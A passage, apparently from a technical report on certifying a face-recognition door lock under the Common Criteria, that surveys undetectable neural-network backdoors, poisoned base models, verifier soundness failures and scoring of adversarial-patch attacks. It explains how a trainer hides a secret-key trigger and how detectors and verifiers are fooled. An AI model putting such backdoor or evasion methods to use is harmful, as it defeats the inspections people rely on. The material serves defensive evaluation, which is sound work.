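The first case is an examiner who can only feed inputs to the network and read its answers. An attacker can add a check to any classifier that changes its answer when the input contains a hidden, valid digital signature. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which most cryptography depends), nobody without the secret key can find an input on which the original and altered networks differ, so testing cannot uncover the flaw. An examiner with access to the weights might still notice the check, because the construction does not hide it.

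Their stronger theorem covers an examiner who has the weights, the structure and the training data. It applies to networks of the form

*f*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)) ),

where *x* is the input, written as a list of numbers. The training program draws every *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random and leaves them alone, and training sets only the *w*ᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws them from a different distribution, which looks random but has a secret key *k* such that each product *g*ᵢ·*k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input shifts every cosine by half a turn. Because cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*, every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

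The theorem states that no efficient program can tell the rigged network from an honestly trained one, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. New encryption standards rely on similar assumptions, so a tool that could detect this flaw in general would be a breakthrough in code-breaking. The trainer uses the prescribed program and data and tampers only with the random numbers. A laboratory that let the developer supply those numbers would therefore miss the flaw even if it verified every step of the training run.

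The remedy for the door takes little work. The developer first finalizes the data and the training program. The laboratory then chooses the seed, from which the program derives every random number.

The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, in which training never changes the random part. Practical networks have many layers, and training adjusts nearly all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the flaw would survive such training. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

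Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, make the sharper criticism that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the 2022 network at least as well as the key holder can. Their own construction avoids this weakness and works for deep networks. It is also harder to detect, because even an examiner with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing. It needs a first layer that is random, untrained and smaller than the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers. The key lets its owner turn any input into a very different one that produces nearly the same output.

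The flaw is alarming for a door that opens when two vectors are close, but the key's owner has to add an exact pattern to the pixels, which is hard to do in front of a camera. The developer can also rule out the construction by training the first layer.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on networks closer to those in actual use. The attacker adds noise to some weights of a trained image classifier and hides the backdoor in that noise. If a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard, no efficient program can distinguish the result from the same classifier with harmless noise. On one standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked in more than 93 per cent of cases, and across all the paper's tests three existing detectors did little better than guessing. The attack reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.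 The guarantee assumes that the examiner has no reason to object to the noise. An evaluator with a hash of the original weights would see at once that someone had changed them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another attack on modern networks, but does not fully prove that an examiner who has the weights cannot detect it.

Other replies favour the defender. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. If the training program could learn what counts as a trigger, so can a defender with the same program and as many labelled examples. The result is reassuring about outsiders who poison data, but a laboratory examining a new product has no examples of triggers to learn from. It also does not cover an attacker who tampers with the weights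 or the random numbers.

It may be possible to remove a flaw without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) by querying the network at random inputs related to the real one and combining the answers. Their proofs require the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function, and nobody has shown that the correct answers in face recognition do.

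### Why the development process has to carry more weight

In ordinary software, evaluators use records of who could change the code, and with which tools, to support what they find in the code itself. They can in principle understand every line, although they sometimes miss back doors hidden by skilled programmers. No evaluator can read a network's weights this way, random tests miss behaviour that needs a trigger, and the theorems give little hope of a general inspection tool. Most of the evidence that nobody has planted a flaw in a network therefore has to come from how the developer made it.

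The strength of that evidence depends on the attacker. Origin records and a two-person rule work well against an outsider or a single corrupt employee, but less well against a dishonest developer, who can invent the records. If the laboratory reviews the training program, chooses the seed and repeats the run, such a developer can tamper only with the data, but that may be enough to compromise the network. A buyer who distrusts the developer should therefore not rely on the network.

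### Base models from other suppliers

Process evidence is weakest when the developer did not carry out most of the process. Training a good network from scratch is expensive, so many developers download or buy a base model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own pictures. They can document the fine-tuning perfectly and still know nothing about the data, the seed or the staff behind the base model. Patel describes the same problem with cryptographic libraries and calls it "inheritance without ownership".

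A dishonest supplier can also poison as much of the training data as it likes, whereas an outsider has to keep the poisoned share low to avoid notice (*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026). Researchers have tested most defences only on data with a low poisoned share.

*Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) describes an attack that alters only the last layer of a public face-recognition network, using a few photographs and no further training. The altered network matched two very different-looking film stars as the same person in 98.5 per cent of comparisons. In most cases, accuracy on everybody else fell by less than 0.05 percentage points. A person's ordinary face triggers the flaw, without a mask or special pattern. Changes to the last layer also look like fine-tuning, so an attacker could republish a popular network as an "improved" version.

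At the door, this alteration would let a specific accomplice in with a specific employee's badge. The laboratory could test 3,000 random strangers without including the accomplice. Zehavi and colleagues found a way to detect their alteration, but then found a variant that evades that method.

The hash of a base model shows that the developer used the file the supplier published. This helps detect changes made in transit, but not a flaw the supplier planted. A developer aiming for high assurance has three options. It can train from scratch on images of known origin, which is realistic for a face network. It can buy a base model only from a supplier that gives the laboratory its data list and run records. Or it can leave the model outside the boundary and treat its score as untrusted, as in the version with the keypad.

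### The configuration list for the door's model

The list below assumes that the developer trains the network from nothing and places the whole unit inside the boundary.

| Item | What the list records | How the laboratory checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | Hash, source, date and contributor of each picture | Compares every file with the list, follows a sample back to the source |
| Labels | Who assigned each one, and every later change | Relabels a sample |
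| Tuning and test pictures | Separate lists in the same form | Looks for people who appear in more than one set |
| Base model | "None" | Repeats the training run from random starting weights |
| Training program and settings | Version, hash, network structure | Reviews the code |
| Random seed | Value, and the date on which the laboratory chose it | Already knows it |
| Training environment | Type and number of GPUs, versions of all software, deterministic settings | Builds the same environment |
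| Run record | Log, hashes of intermediate weights, who had access | Compares it with the repeated run |
| Trained weights | Hash | Compares it with the result of the repeated run |
| Compression | Tool, settings, any pictures it used | Repeats it |
| Shipped weights | Hash and signature | Reads them out of a unit bought like any other |
| Image preparation | Version of the code that crops and brightens the picture | Reviews the code |
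| Inference software | Version, including the mathematical library | Reviews the code and confirms the version in the unit |
| Processor | Exact model | Opens the unit |
| Threshold | Value | Reads it from the unit |

Developers can easily forget image preparation because they tend to think of it as routine supporting code. If an update crops faces more tightly, the network receives images unlike those it was trained on, and its error rate can change even with the same weights.

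The processor is on the list because the same weights can give different results on different chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that a single GPU typically repeats its own results, but two generations of GPU may add the same numbers in a different order. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites measurements on a language model with 7 billion weights, where changing the GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points. The effect is probably far smaller for a face network, because it produces one short list of numbers instead of a long text and small errors have less room to build up. But a score just below the threshold on one chip could still be just above it on another. If the door's maker runs out of a processor and substitutes a newer one, the laboratory's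 measurements no longer strictly apply to the units built with the new processor.

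## Testing the model and proving properties of it

Once the laboratory has matched the hash of the shipped weights, it knows which network is in the door unit, but not how often that network lets strangers in. It can estimate this by having strangers try the unit and counting how often they get in. It can also run a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the network gives the right answer for every picture in a defined set. Such proofs are exact, but for image networks they mostly cover very small changes to a picture.

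### How many strangers the laboratory needs

The small security case for the door unit relied on 3,000 attempts without a wrong acceptance. That number comes from a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the unit accepts a stranger. If *n* strangers try independently, the chance that the unit turns all of them away is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A unit at the limit of 1 in 1,000 should pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time, so the laboratory needs

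(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, with *p* = 0.001.

Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) = 2.9957 / 0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2,

or 2,995 attempts. For small *p* the answer is close to 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The confidence of 95 per cent describes the test: a unit over the limit would fail it at least 95 times in 100. It does not mean that a unit that passed has a 95 per cent chance of being within the limit.

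The same formula gives the number of attempts for the door's other error rates.

| Requirement | Limit | Attempts needed if none goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Badge holders turned away | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| Each type of fake | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Strangers showing their own face | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Strangers, at the stricter limit for phones | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A test that allows no errors often fails good products. A unit that accepts only 1 stranger in 5,000 would pass the test of 2,995 attempts just over half the time. The laboratory can instead run 10,000 attempts and allow up to four errors. A unit at the maximum permitted error rate then passes about 3 per cent of the time, and the 1-in-5,000 unit about 95 per cent.

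The two sides have to agree on the plan before the trial starts. If the laboratory sees an error in the first 2,995 attempts and agrees to start again with new strangers, a unit whose error rate is exactly at the limit gets two 5 per cent chances of passing, so it passes nearly 10 per cent of the time.

Setting a separate limit for each group multiplies the testing required. Three age bands, two sexes and two ranges of skin tone make 12 groups, and the shortest test then needs almost 36,000 attempts in total. Few laboratories could recruit that many people for live trials at a door. They could run most comparisons on stored photographs and use fewer people in the live trials, but stored photographs test only the network, not the camera or the lighting.

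### What makes the figure misleading

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Recruiting 3,000 strangers is expensive, so a developer might ask 100 people to try 30 badges each. Suppose that 2 per cent of people have a face that the network confuses with 1 badge holder in 10, and that it never confuses anyone else. The overall rate is then 2 in 1,000, twice the limit.

| Strangers | Badges each | Chance that this unit passes without an error |
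|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.2 per cent |
| 100 | 30 | 14 per cent |
| 10 | 300 | 82 per cent |

All three tests have 3,000 attempts, but the last one probably included no one with a troublesome face. Photographs make the shortcut even more tempting, because pictures of only 78 people form 3,003 different pairs. An evaluator should look in the test report for the number of people as well as the number of comparisons. The people also have to be new to the developer, because results look too good on a test set that the developer has already tuned against.

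A large and independent sample can still come from the wrong population. A network might, for example, accept 1 in 5,000 strangers under 40 but 1 in 400 older ones, because its training pictures included few older people. If nine out of ten test strangers are under 40, the measured rate will be around 0.43 in 1,000, and the unit will pass the test of 10,000 attempts more often than not. At a site where half the strangers are over 40, the rate is 1.35 in 1,000. The 95 per cent confidence level accounts for bad luck in drawing the sample but not for drawing it from the wrong group.

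The figure also does not cover attackers, who might wear glasses with a pattern that no random stranger would choose and adjust it after each refusal.

Directed searches are better than random sampling at finding harmful inputs, but they also miss some. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks, some taking only ten numbers as input, to give a wrong answer at secret inputs and the right answer nearby. They then searched for the wrong answers with strong attack programs, one of which started 1,000 times and took 5,000 steps each time. They kept the 206 wrong answers that none of the programs had found.

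### Proving a property for a whole set of pictures

A verifier deals with all the pictures in a set at once. Take a photograph *x*₀ of a stranger and a small number *ε*. With *s* for the score and *t* for the threshold, the property is

for every picture *x* whose colour values each differ from those of *x*₀ by at most *ε*, *s*(*x*) < *t*.

The property to prove is that no slight change to this photograph opens the door. A typical face network takes colour pictures of 112 by 112 pixels, each with 37,632 colour values. If each value may move up or down by at most 2 of its 256 steps, there are 5 to the power of 37,632 possible pictures, a number with more than 26,000 digits and far too many to test one by one.

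A verifier returns one of three results: a proof, a counterexample (a picture in the set that opens the door), or no decision in the time allowed. A verifier is sound if everything it claims to have proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Soundness matters more for security, because an incomplete verifier only leaves some true properties unproved.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the proofs work. Besides multiplying and adding, most networks replace negative numbers by zero at many points. Each such point is a neuron. The example has two of them, and its pictures have two pixels, *a* and *b*:

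*h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*)
*h*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*)
*s* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Both pixels of the stranger's photograph have brightness 5, so the score is 0. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 1, and the door opens at a score of 3.

The simplest method is bound propagation, which carries the range of possible values through the network. Both pixels lie between 4 and 6, so *a* − *b* lies between −2 and 2, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 2. The score therefore lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is above the threshold, the method has not proved that the score stays below the threshold, but it has not found an input that exceeds it either. The bound is too loose because it allows *h*₁ and *h*₂ to reach 2 together, which would require each pixel to be brighter than the other.

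A complete search removes the slack by splitting the problem into cases. If *a* is at least *b*, then *h*₂ is 0, and if *b* is larger, then *h*₁ is 0. The score is at most 2 in both cases, which is below the threshold of 3, so the door stays closed for every allowed change. If the threshold were 1.5, the search would find a counterexample, such as *a* = 6 and *b* = 4, which give a score of 2.

Better bounds can avoid the split. For any *z* between −2 and 2, max(0, *z*) is at most *z*/2 + 1. Applying this line to both neurons gives

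*s* ≤ (*a* − *b*)/2 + 1 + (*b* − *a*)/2 + 1 = 2.

The pixels cancel because the method tracks how each number depends on the input. In larger networks the lines leave gaps that do not cancel, so the leading tools use branch and bound: they compute such bounds first and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose. Each split can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. No known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

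### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). In July 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports that the main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182 with a counterexample.

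The total hides large differences. The table gives the winner's results for some of the benchmarks, which are sets of related problems.

| Task of the networks | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions between aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Detecting malware | 0.1 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Sorting small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
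| Sorting small photographs, with a transformer (the type of network behind language models) | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sorting large photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Almost a third of the problems concern two tiny text classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 weights. Without them, the winner's share falls to 91 per cent. The network with 138 million weights is weaker evidence that verifiers scale than its size suggests, because some of its 18 properties allow only one pixel to change. The team behind α,β-CROWN also removed the easiest problems from three of the benchmarks it proposed, including both sets of small photographs in the table. The shares therefore cannot be used to predict how a verifier would do on the door's network, especially as none of the benchmarks involves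 comparing faces.

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this lowers its accuracy. One of the benchmark's networks sorts small photographs into ten classes. Its developer trained it to withstand changes of up to 2 in 255 brightness steps, and it sorts 83.5 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct and stable for 66.0 per cent of them. Another network, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, sorts 57.2 per cent correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer correct and stable for 35.5 per cent. A door unit that lost this much accuracy would either turn away many staff or let in far too many strangers.

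### When the verifier is wrong

A laboratory that accepts a proof relies on the program that produced it. In the competition's main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, including the winner, which gave one. The worst result, 955 incorrect answers, came from an unfinished tool whose code for writing out counterexamples was faulty, so many of those errors were in the reporting of results, not the reasoning behind them. The second-placed tool made no detected errors. Its developers had Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, write it in two months.

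These counts are a minimum, because the organisers mostly do not know the right answers and can show that a claimed proof is false only if another tool finds a counterexample. In the transformer benchmark, a tool named ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, against 123 for the winner, and received full points because nobody refuted any of them. ACT may be better at this kind of network, but Zhou and colleagues note that a verifier named Marabou also claimed 100 per cent on a transformer benchmark in the 2023 competition, and its claims later turned out to be unsound.

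Zhou and colleagues built their networks to catch such errors. They know that a wrong answer exists, so any claimed proof must be false. They tested four verifiers and found faults in three, including versions of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. On one network, both tools "proved" all nine false properties in at least one of their settings. The cause was a shared library that made a wrong assumption about layers that average neighbouring pixels. Its developers have since corrected it. Because both tools had the same fault, an evaluator could have wrongly taken their agreement as confirmation.

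General program verifiers, which examine the code that runs a network, have not provided a workaround. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), several of them returned mostly inconclusive results on 912 test problems, and 3 per cent of the verdicts were wrong.

Other formal tools also have bugs, so it would be unfair to hold neural-network verifiers to a higher standard. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that random testing found fifty bugs in Frama-C, an established tool for analysing C programs, although the paper's author is not convinced that such bugs are very dangerous in practice. Some verifiers for ordinary software write out each proof so that a small independent program can check it. This helps, but *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes two such checkers that accepted false proofs, and a tool that misread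 its input and correctly proved the wrong statement. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, but for now an evaluator usually gets only the verifier's verdict.

Even a faultless verifier can give misleading results, because it normally analyzes the network as if it computed with exact numbers, while the product uses rounded ones. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this difference in *No Soundness in the Real World*. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes to 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which keeps fewer digits. An attacker can build such a sum into a network and use the result as a switch, so that the network behaves well in one computing environment and wrongly in another. The switch can also depend on the order in which numbers are added. Szász et al. built networks that misled every verifier they tested.

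The door's developer has two defences. The first is to repeat the training run from reviewed code, which would expose weights altered to contain a switch. The second is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on its rounding error. Szász and colleagues mention this as a way to get proofs that hold for the product itself, and small processors often use fixed-point arithmetic anyway.

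### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, developed in 2018 and 2019, only needs to run the network many times, whereas bound propagation has to follow every neuron. It also changes how the product works. For each attempt, the unit would make several hundred copies of the camera image, add random noise to every colour value in each copy, and run the network on all of them. The majority decision would determine whether the door opens.

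Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and let *p* now be the probability that the network gives the majority answer on a noisy copy. The majority answer then stays the same for every change to the picture that is shorter than

*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed number lies less than *z* standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. The guarantee holds because a short change moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the result of the vote cannot change.

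The unit has to estimate *p* from a sample. The calculation for the strangers applies again: if 299 noisy copies all give the same answer, *p* is at least 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence. With *σ* = 0.25,

*R* = 0.25 × 2.326 ≈ 0.58.

A distance of 0.58 is very short. Spread evenly over the 37,632 colour values of the face picture, it is 0.58/√37,632 ≈ 0.003 per value, or 0.3 per cent of the range, which is less than one of the 256 brightness steps. Concentrated in one colour value of one pixel, it is too small to change that value from zero to its maximum.

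Suppose a pair of glasses with a printed pattern covers 5 per cent of the picture and changes the colour values there by half the range. The length of this change is 0.5 × √1,882 ≈ 21.7, about 37 times the guaranteed distance. To guarantee the answer against this change at the same *p*, the unit would need noise with a standard deviation of 9.3, more than nine times the whole range from black to white. No network could find a face in such a picture. Using more copies with the original noise does not help much either, because raising *R* from 0.58 to 1 takes about 95,000 copies per attempt, all of which must give the same answer.

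The method suits large networks because the formula does not depend on what is inside them. Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, offer a statistical mode for networks too large for their exact methods. This mode uses a different technique, but its guarantees are also only probabilistic.

### From a proved property to a security requirement

The proofs cover small changes to pixel values, but the data centre has to guard against what people can do in front of a camera. An attacker at the door can put on glasses, tilt their head or hold up a photograph, but cannot brighten a single pixel by two steps. Anyone who can change individual pixels already has access to the cable or the controller, and would have little reason to keep the changes small.

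Some researchers have tried to describe physical changes instead. One competition benchmark, for networks that recognise objects in a room, covers all the pictures a camera could take during a slight movement. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties and refuted 6, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. In another benchmark, a second neural network generates the distorted pictures, which makes larger changes possible. The proof then covers the distortions that the second network can generate, and someone has to show that these are the ones that occur.

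A proof about one photograph also does not cover the next stranger. The laboratory can partly solve this by combining the two methods. If a verifier proves, for 2,995 strangers whom the laboratory drew at random, that no change of up to 2 brightness steps opens the door, then with 95 per cent confidence at most 1 in 1,000 strangers could get in with such a change. A functional requirement can take this form, a limit over a stated set of input changes. In practice the plan would probably fail, because every undecided case has to count against the network, and the best verifier left one problem in five undecided on the small photographs with 100 classes.

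The properties that can be proved are much closer to real requirements when a model has few inputs and each has a meaning. The aircraft networks receive five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and their properties cover whole ranges of situations. In another benchmark, for small control systems with two to six inputs, the property must hold in every state the system can be in, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems. A learned component that used the number of failed attempts, the time of day and the controller's temperature to decide whether to raise an alarm would be a good candidate for such a proof.

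The developer may be able to prove a modest property of the face network, that no number in its calculation grows too large for the processor. This matters because the lock rules require a valid number as the score, and faulty arithmetic could produce something else. The developer can start bound propagation from every possible picture instead of the neighbourhood of one. The resulting bounds will be far too loose to show whom the network accepts, but they may be tight enough to prove this property. The result would hold for every input, including one from an attacker.

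### How these proofs compare with EAL6 and EAL7

At first sight, the top two assurance levels call for a mathematical proof about a network. The table compares the formal evidence they require with the kind of proof typical of the competition.

| | Formal evidence at EAL6 and EAL7 | Typical proof about an image network |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer proves | The rules of a security policy hold; at EAL7, also that the high-level design agrees with the specification | Small changes to one picture do not alter the decision |
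| What the proof covers | Every state of the formal model | One picture and its close neighbours |
| What the proof is about | A description of the product | The weights |
| What the evaluator can check | The model, the proof and its link to the requirements | Usually the property and the verifier's verdict |

There is a reasonable case for accepting such proofs. The property is precise, and the mathematics is as strict as any in a conventional evaluation. At EAL7, a developer proves properties of the design and then relies on mapping and testing to connect it to the code, whereas a verifier works on the weights themselves. The standard lets the developer select the policies, so a developer could select "no change of up to 2 brightness steps turns a refusal into an acceptance". Aviation is also moving in this direction. Agogino and colleagues list formal methods for specifying and checking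 properties among the evidence for learned components. Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark to the competition, arguing that approval of safety-critical aircraft functions depends on high-assurance verification methods. The benchmark's networks estimate how long a mechanical part will last, and the best tools settled all 62 problems.

The opposing view is that the standard's formal evidence has to start from a security policy and work downwards. That evidence is meant to show that the product enforces the policy in every state, and no buyer has asked for a policy about 2 brightness steps. The developer would be choosing that policy because a tool can prove it. Proofs about 3,000 photographs, however strict, also cover only a sample of all pictures. The evaluator would also have to trust a verifier from a field in which several leading tools have recently reported false proofs.

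For the claim that the unit keeps strangers out, the second view is more convincing. The proofs start from photographs that people have labelled, so they do not define what a stranger is. The first view is stronger for small networks with meaningful inputs, where a property can match a rule that the buyer wants. As with other questions about weights, a developer who wants credit for such a proof at EAL6 has to agree on it with the scheme in advance.

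Unlike the proofs about the face network, the proof about the door's controller covers every state of the controller, starts from a rule that matters to the data centre, and can be followed line by line by an evaluator. It is the kind of formal model EAL6 requires. The developer can still submit the proofs about the face network as additional test evidence, stating the size of the permitted changes next to each result so that nobody assumes the proofs cover attacks that use a pair of glasses.

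## Vulnerability analysis: rating how hard the model is to attack

The vulnerability analysis in the Common Criteria covers attackers who prepare for the specific product, whom trials with random strangers and proofs about tiny changes to a picture both leave out. Evaluators look for weaknesses, try to exploit them, and score the effort behind every attack that works. The product passes if each of those attacks took more effort than the attackers named in the claim are capable of.

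### Five levels of searching

AVA_VAN is the standard's name for this family of requirements. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the version of the evaluation method that schemes apply, contains the scoring rules. According to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a guide from the testing company atsec, *CEM:2022* has the same content as ISO/IEC 18045:2022.

| Level | Used in | How the evaluators search | Attackers to resist | Lowest score a working attack may have |
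|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | EAL1 | Public sources | Basic | 10 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | EAL2, EAL3 | Also the developer's documents, without a fixed plan | Basic | 10 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | EAL4 | The same, concentrating on parts that caused concern | Enhanced-Basic | 14 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | EAL5 | All the design evidence, by a method described in advance | Moderate | 20 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | EAL6, EAL7 | The same | High | 25 |

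From EAL5 upwards, evaluators must examine all the evidence and consider five general kinds of weakness. For the door, these could be a stored picture fed into the camera cable (bypassing), replaced weights (tampering), repeated guessing (direct attack), a score that leaks through the unit's response time (monitoring), and a guide that leads administrators to set the wrong threshold (misuse). If a mechanism is probabilistic and depends on what people choose or enter, evaluators have to assume the worst case. For the door, this could reasonably mean assuming that the thief steals the badge whose owner is easiest to imitate.

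Evaluators do not have to look for attacks beyond the claimed level, as the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) confirms. If they find one anyway, they report it as a residual vulnerability and the product still passes, so a certified product may have a weakness that the laboratory knows about.

### How the points add up

The score is the sum of five factors.

| Factor | Points |
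|---|---|
| Elapsed time, to find the attack and carry it out | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 2 weeks 2, 1 month 4, 2 months 7, 3 months 10, 4 months 13, 5 months 15, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
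| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

An attack that scores 0 to 9 points requires Basic attack potential. A score of 10 to 13 requires Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more beyond High.

Common Criteria gives the example of a terminal with pass numbers of four to six different digits, where an attacker can try 60 numbers an hour. Guessing a four-digit number takes about 42 hours on average. A layman can do it without special equipment, so the attack gets 1 point and the terminal would fail at every level. The door unit blocks a badge after three failures to prevent this.

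A thief who shows a stolen badge and their own face gets in about once in 1,000 attempts. This attack also scores very low, but the unit does not fail, because the functional requirement permits that success rate. Evaluators may also depart from the table when an attack relies on unlikely luck.

### A worked rating

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a network misclassify the object or person carrying it. The proposal for ISO/IEC 25959, on the British Standards Institution's page *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, mentions a patch that makes a car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A patch could also be a pair of printed glasses that makes the network identify a thief as the badge holder.

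Suppose evaluators get such glasses to work reliably against the door unit. The points below are illustrative, and a laboratory with a real unit might choose others.

| Factor | First attacker | Points | Attacker with a public tool | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two months to design the pattern and make it work in print | 7 | A few days | 1 |
| Expertise | Expert in attacks on neural networks | 6 | Layman | 0 |
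| Knowledge of the product | Installer's manual, which the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement | 3 | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | One purchased unit for practice, a few minutes at the door | 1 | The same | 1 |
| Equipment | Attack programs written for the purpose, rented GPUs | 4 | A download and a colour printer | 0 |
| **Total** | | **21** | | **2** |

The attack scores 21 points, which means it requires High attack potential, so the unit passes at EAL5 but fails at EAL6. Once someone publishes a tool for the attack, the unchanged unit fails even at EAL1.

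The first total is also sensitive to the estimate of attack time. If the laboratory thinks one month would be enough, the attack scores 18 and the unit fails at EAL5. The standard describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators choose values in between, so a verdict can depend on a judgement about a few weeks.

Evaluators also consider security measures at the site. A guard watching the entrance might notice strange glasses, and if the Security Target requires such a guard, the evaluators may judge the attack infeasible. The certificate then depends on the guard staying alert, even at night.

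Smart cards have their own scoring table, in *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes for the European scheme. The table scores the discovery of an attack separately from its later use, according to *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), a set of slides from an industry body for secure chips. Separate scores suit published attacks better, because evaluators can see how little work is left for a second attacker.

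O'Donoghue complains, however, that laboratories apply the smart-card table to products it was never meant for. Cards often share a secret key, so breaking one card can break a whole class of them, whereas many newer devices each have their own key. The door's network resembles the older cards because every unit ships with the same weights, so glasses that fool one unit will probably fool the others.

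Rating attacks that combine several flaws is another unsolved problem. O'Donoghue describes a published attack on a phone's protected processing area that chained four flaws, each rated at only 6 to 8 points in the discovery phase. The generic method includes a warning that one weakness can make another easier to exploit, but no formula for combining their scores.

### A table for deep learning

ISO/IEC 25959 is meant to provide a scoring table for deep-learning image recognition, including face recognition. According to the proposal, the generic table contains nothing specific to attacks on such models, and its four grades of attacker do not match the three assurance levels in EU cybersecurity law.

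It also describes a practical problem for evaluators, who have to search public sources for attacks. From EAL4, that search includes academic papers. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published about 2,750 papers with "adversarial attacks" in the title, against 57 with "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. At that rate, about 75 more papers on adversarial attacks appear every 30 days. Under the Swedish scheme, evaluators should repeat their search of public vulnerability databases once it is 30 days old.

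The new table would help evaluators decide which papers to ignore. It would express the five factors in terms the papers use, such as GPU time, the number of queries an attack needs, and whether the attacker knows the weights. For low-risk products, evaluators would consider only attackers who know little about the model and do not train networks of their own. For products at significant risk, they would concentrate on attacks that use physical objects and have worked in the real world. For high-risk products, they would assume an attacker who knows everything about the model, including the training data and the defences.

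A data centre door belongs in the high-risk group, so the filter would save its evaluators little reading. The proposal also gives no point values.

ISO/IEC began the project on 18 September 2025. It was at the working-draft stage in March 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026), and ISO still listed it in the preparatory phase in June. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the summary of a conference talk planned for 1 October, says that eight editors from China, South Korea, Japan and the United States are developing attack scenarios. They may later try out the scores on a sample product. For now, a laboratory has to adapt the generic table itself and agree the result with its scheme.

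### Why the factors are hard to judge for a model

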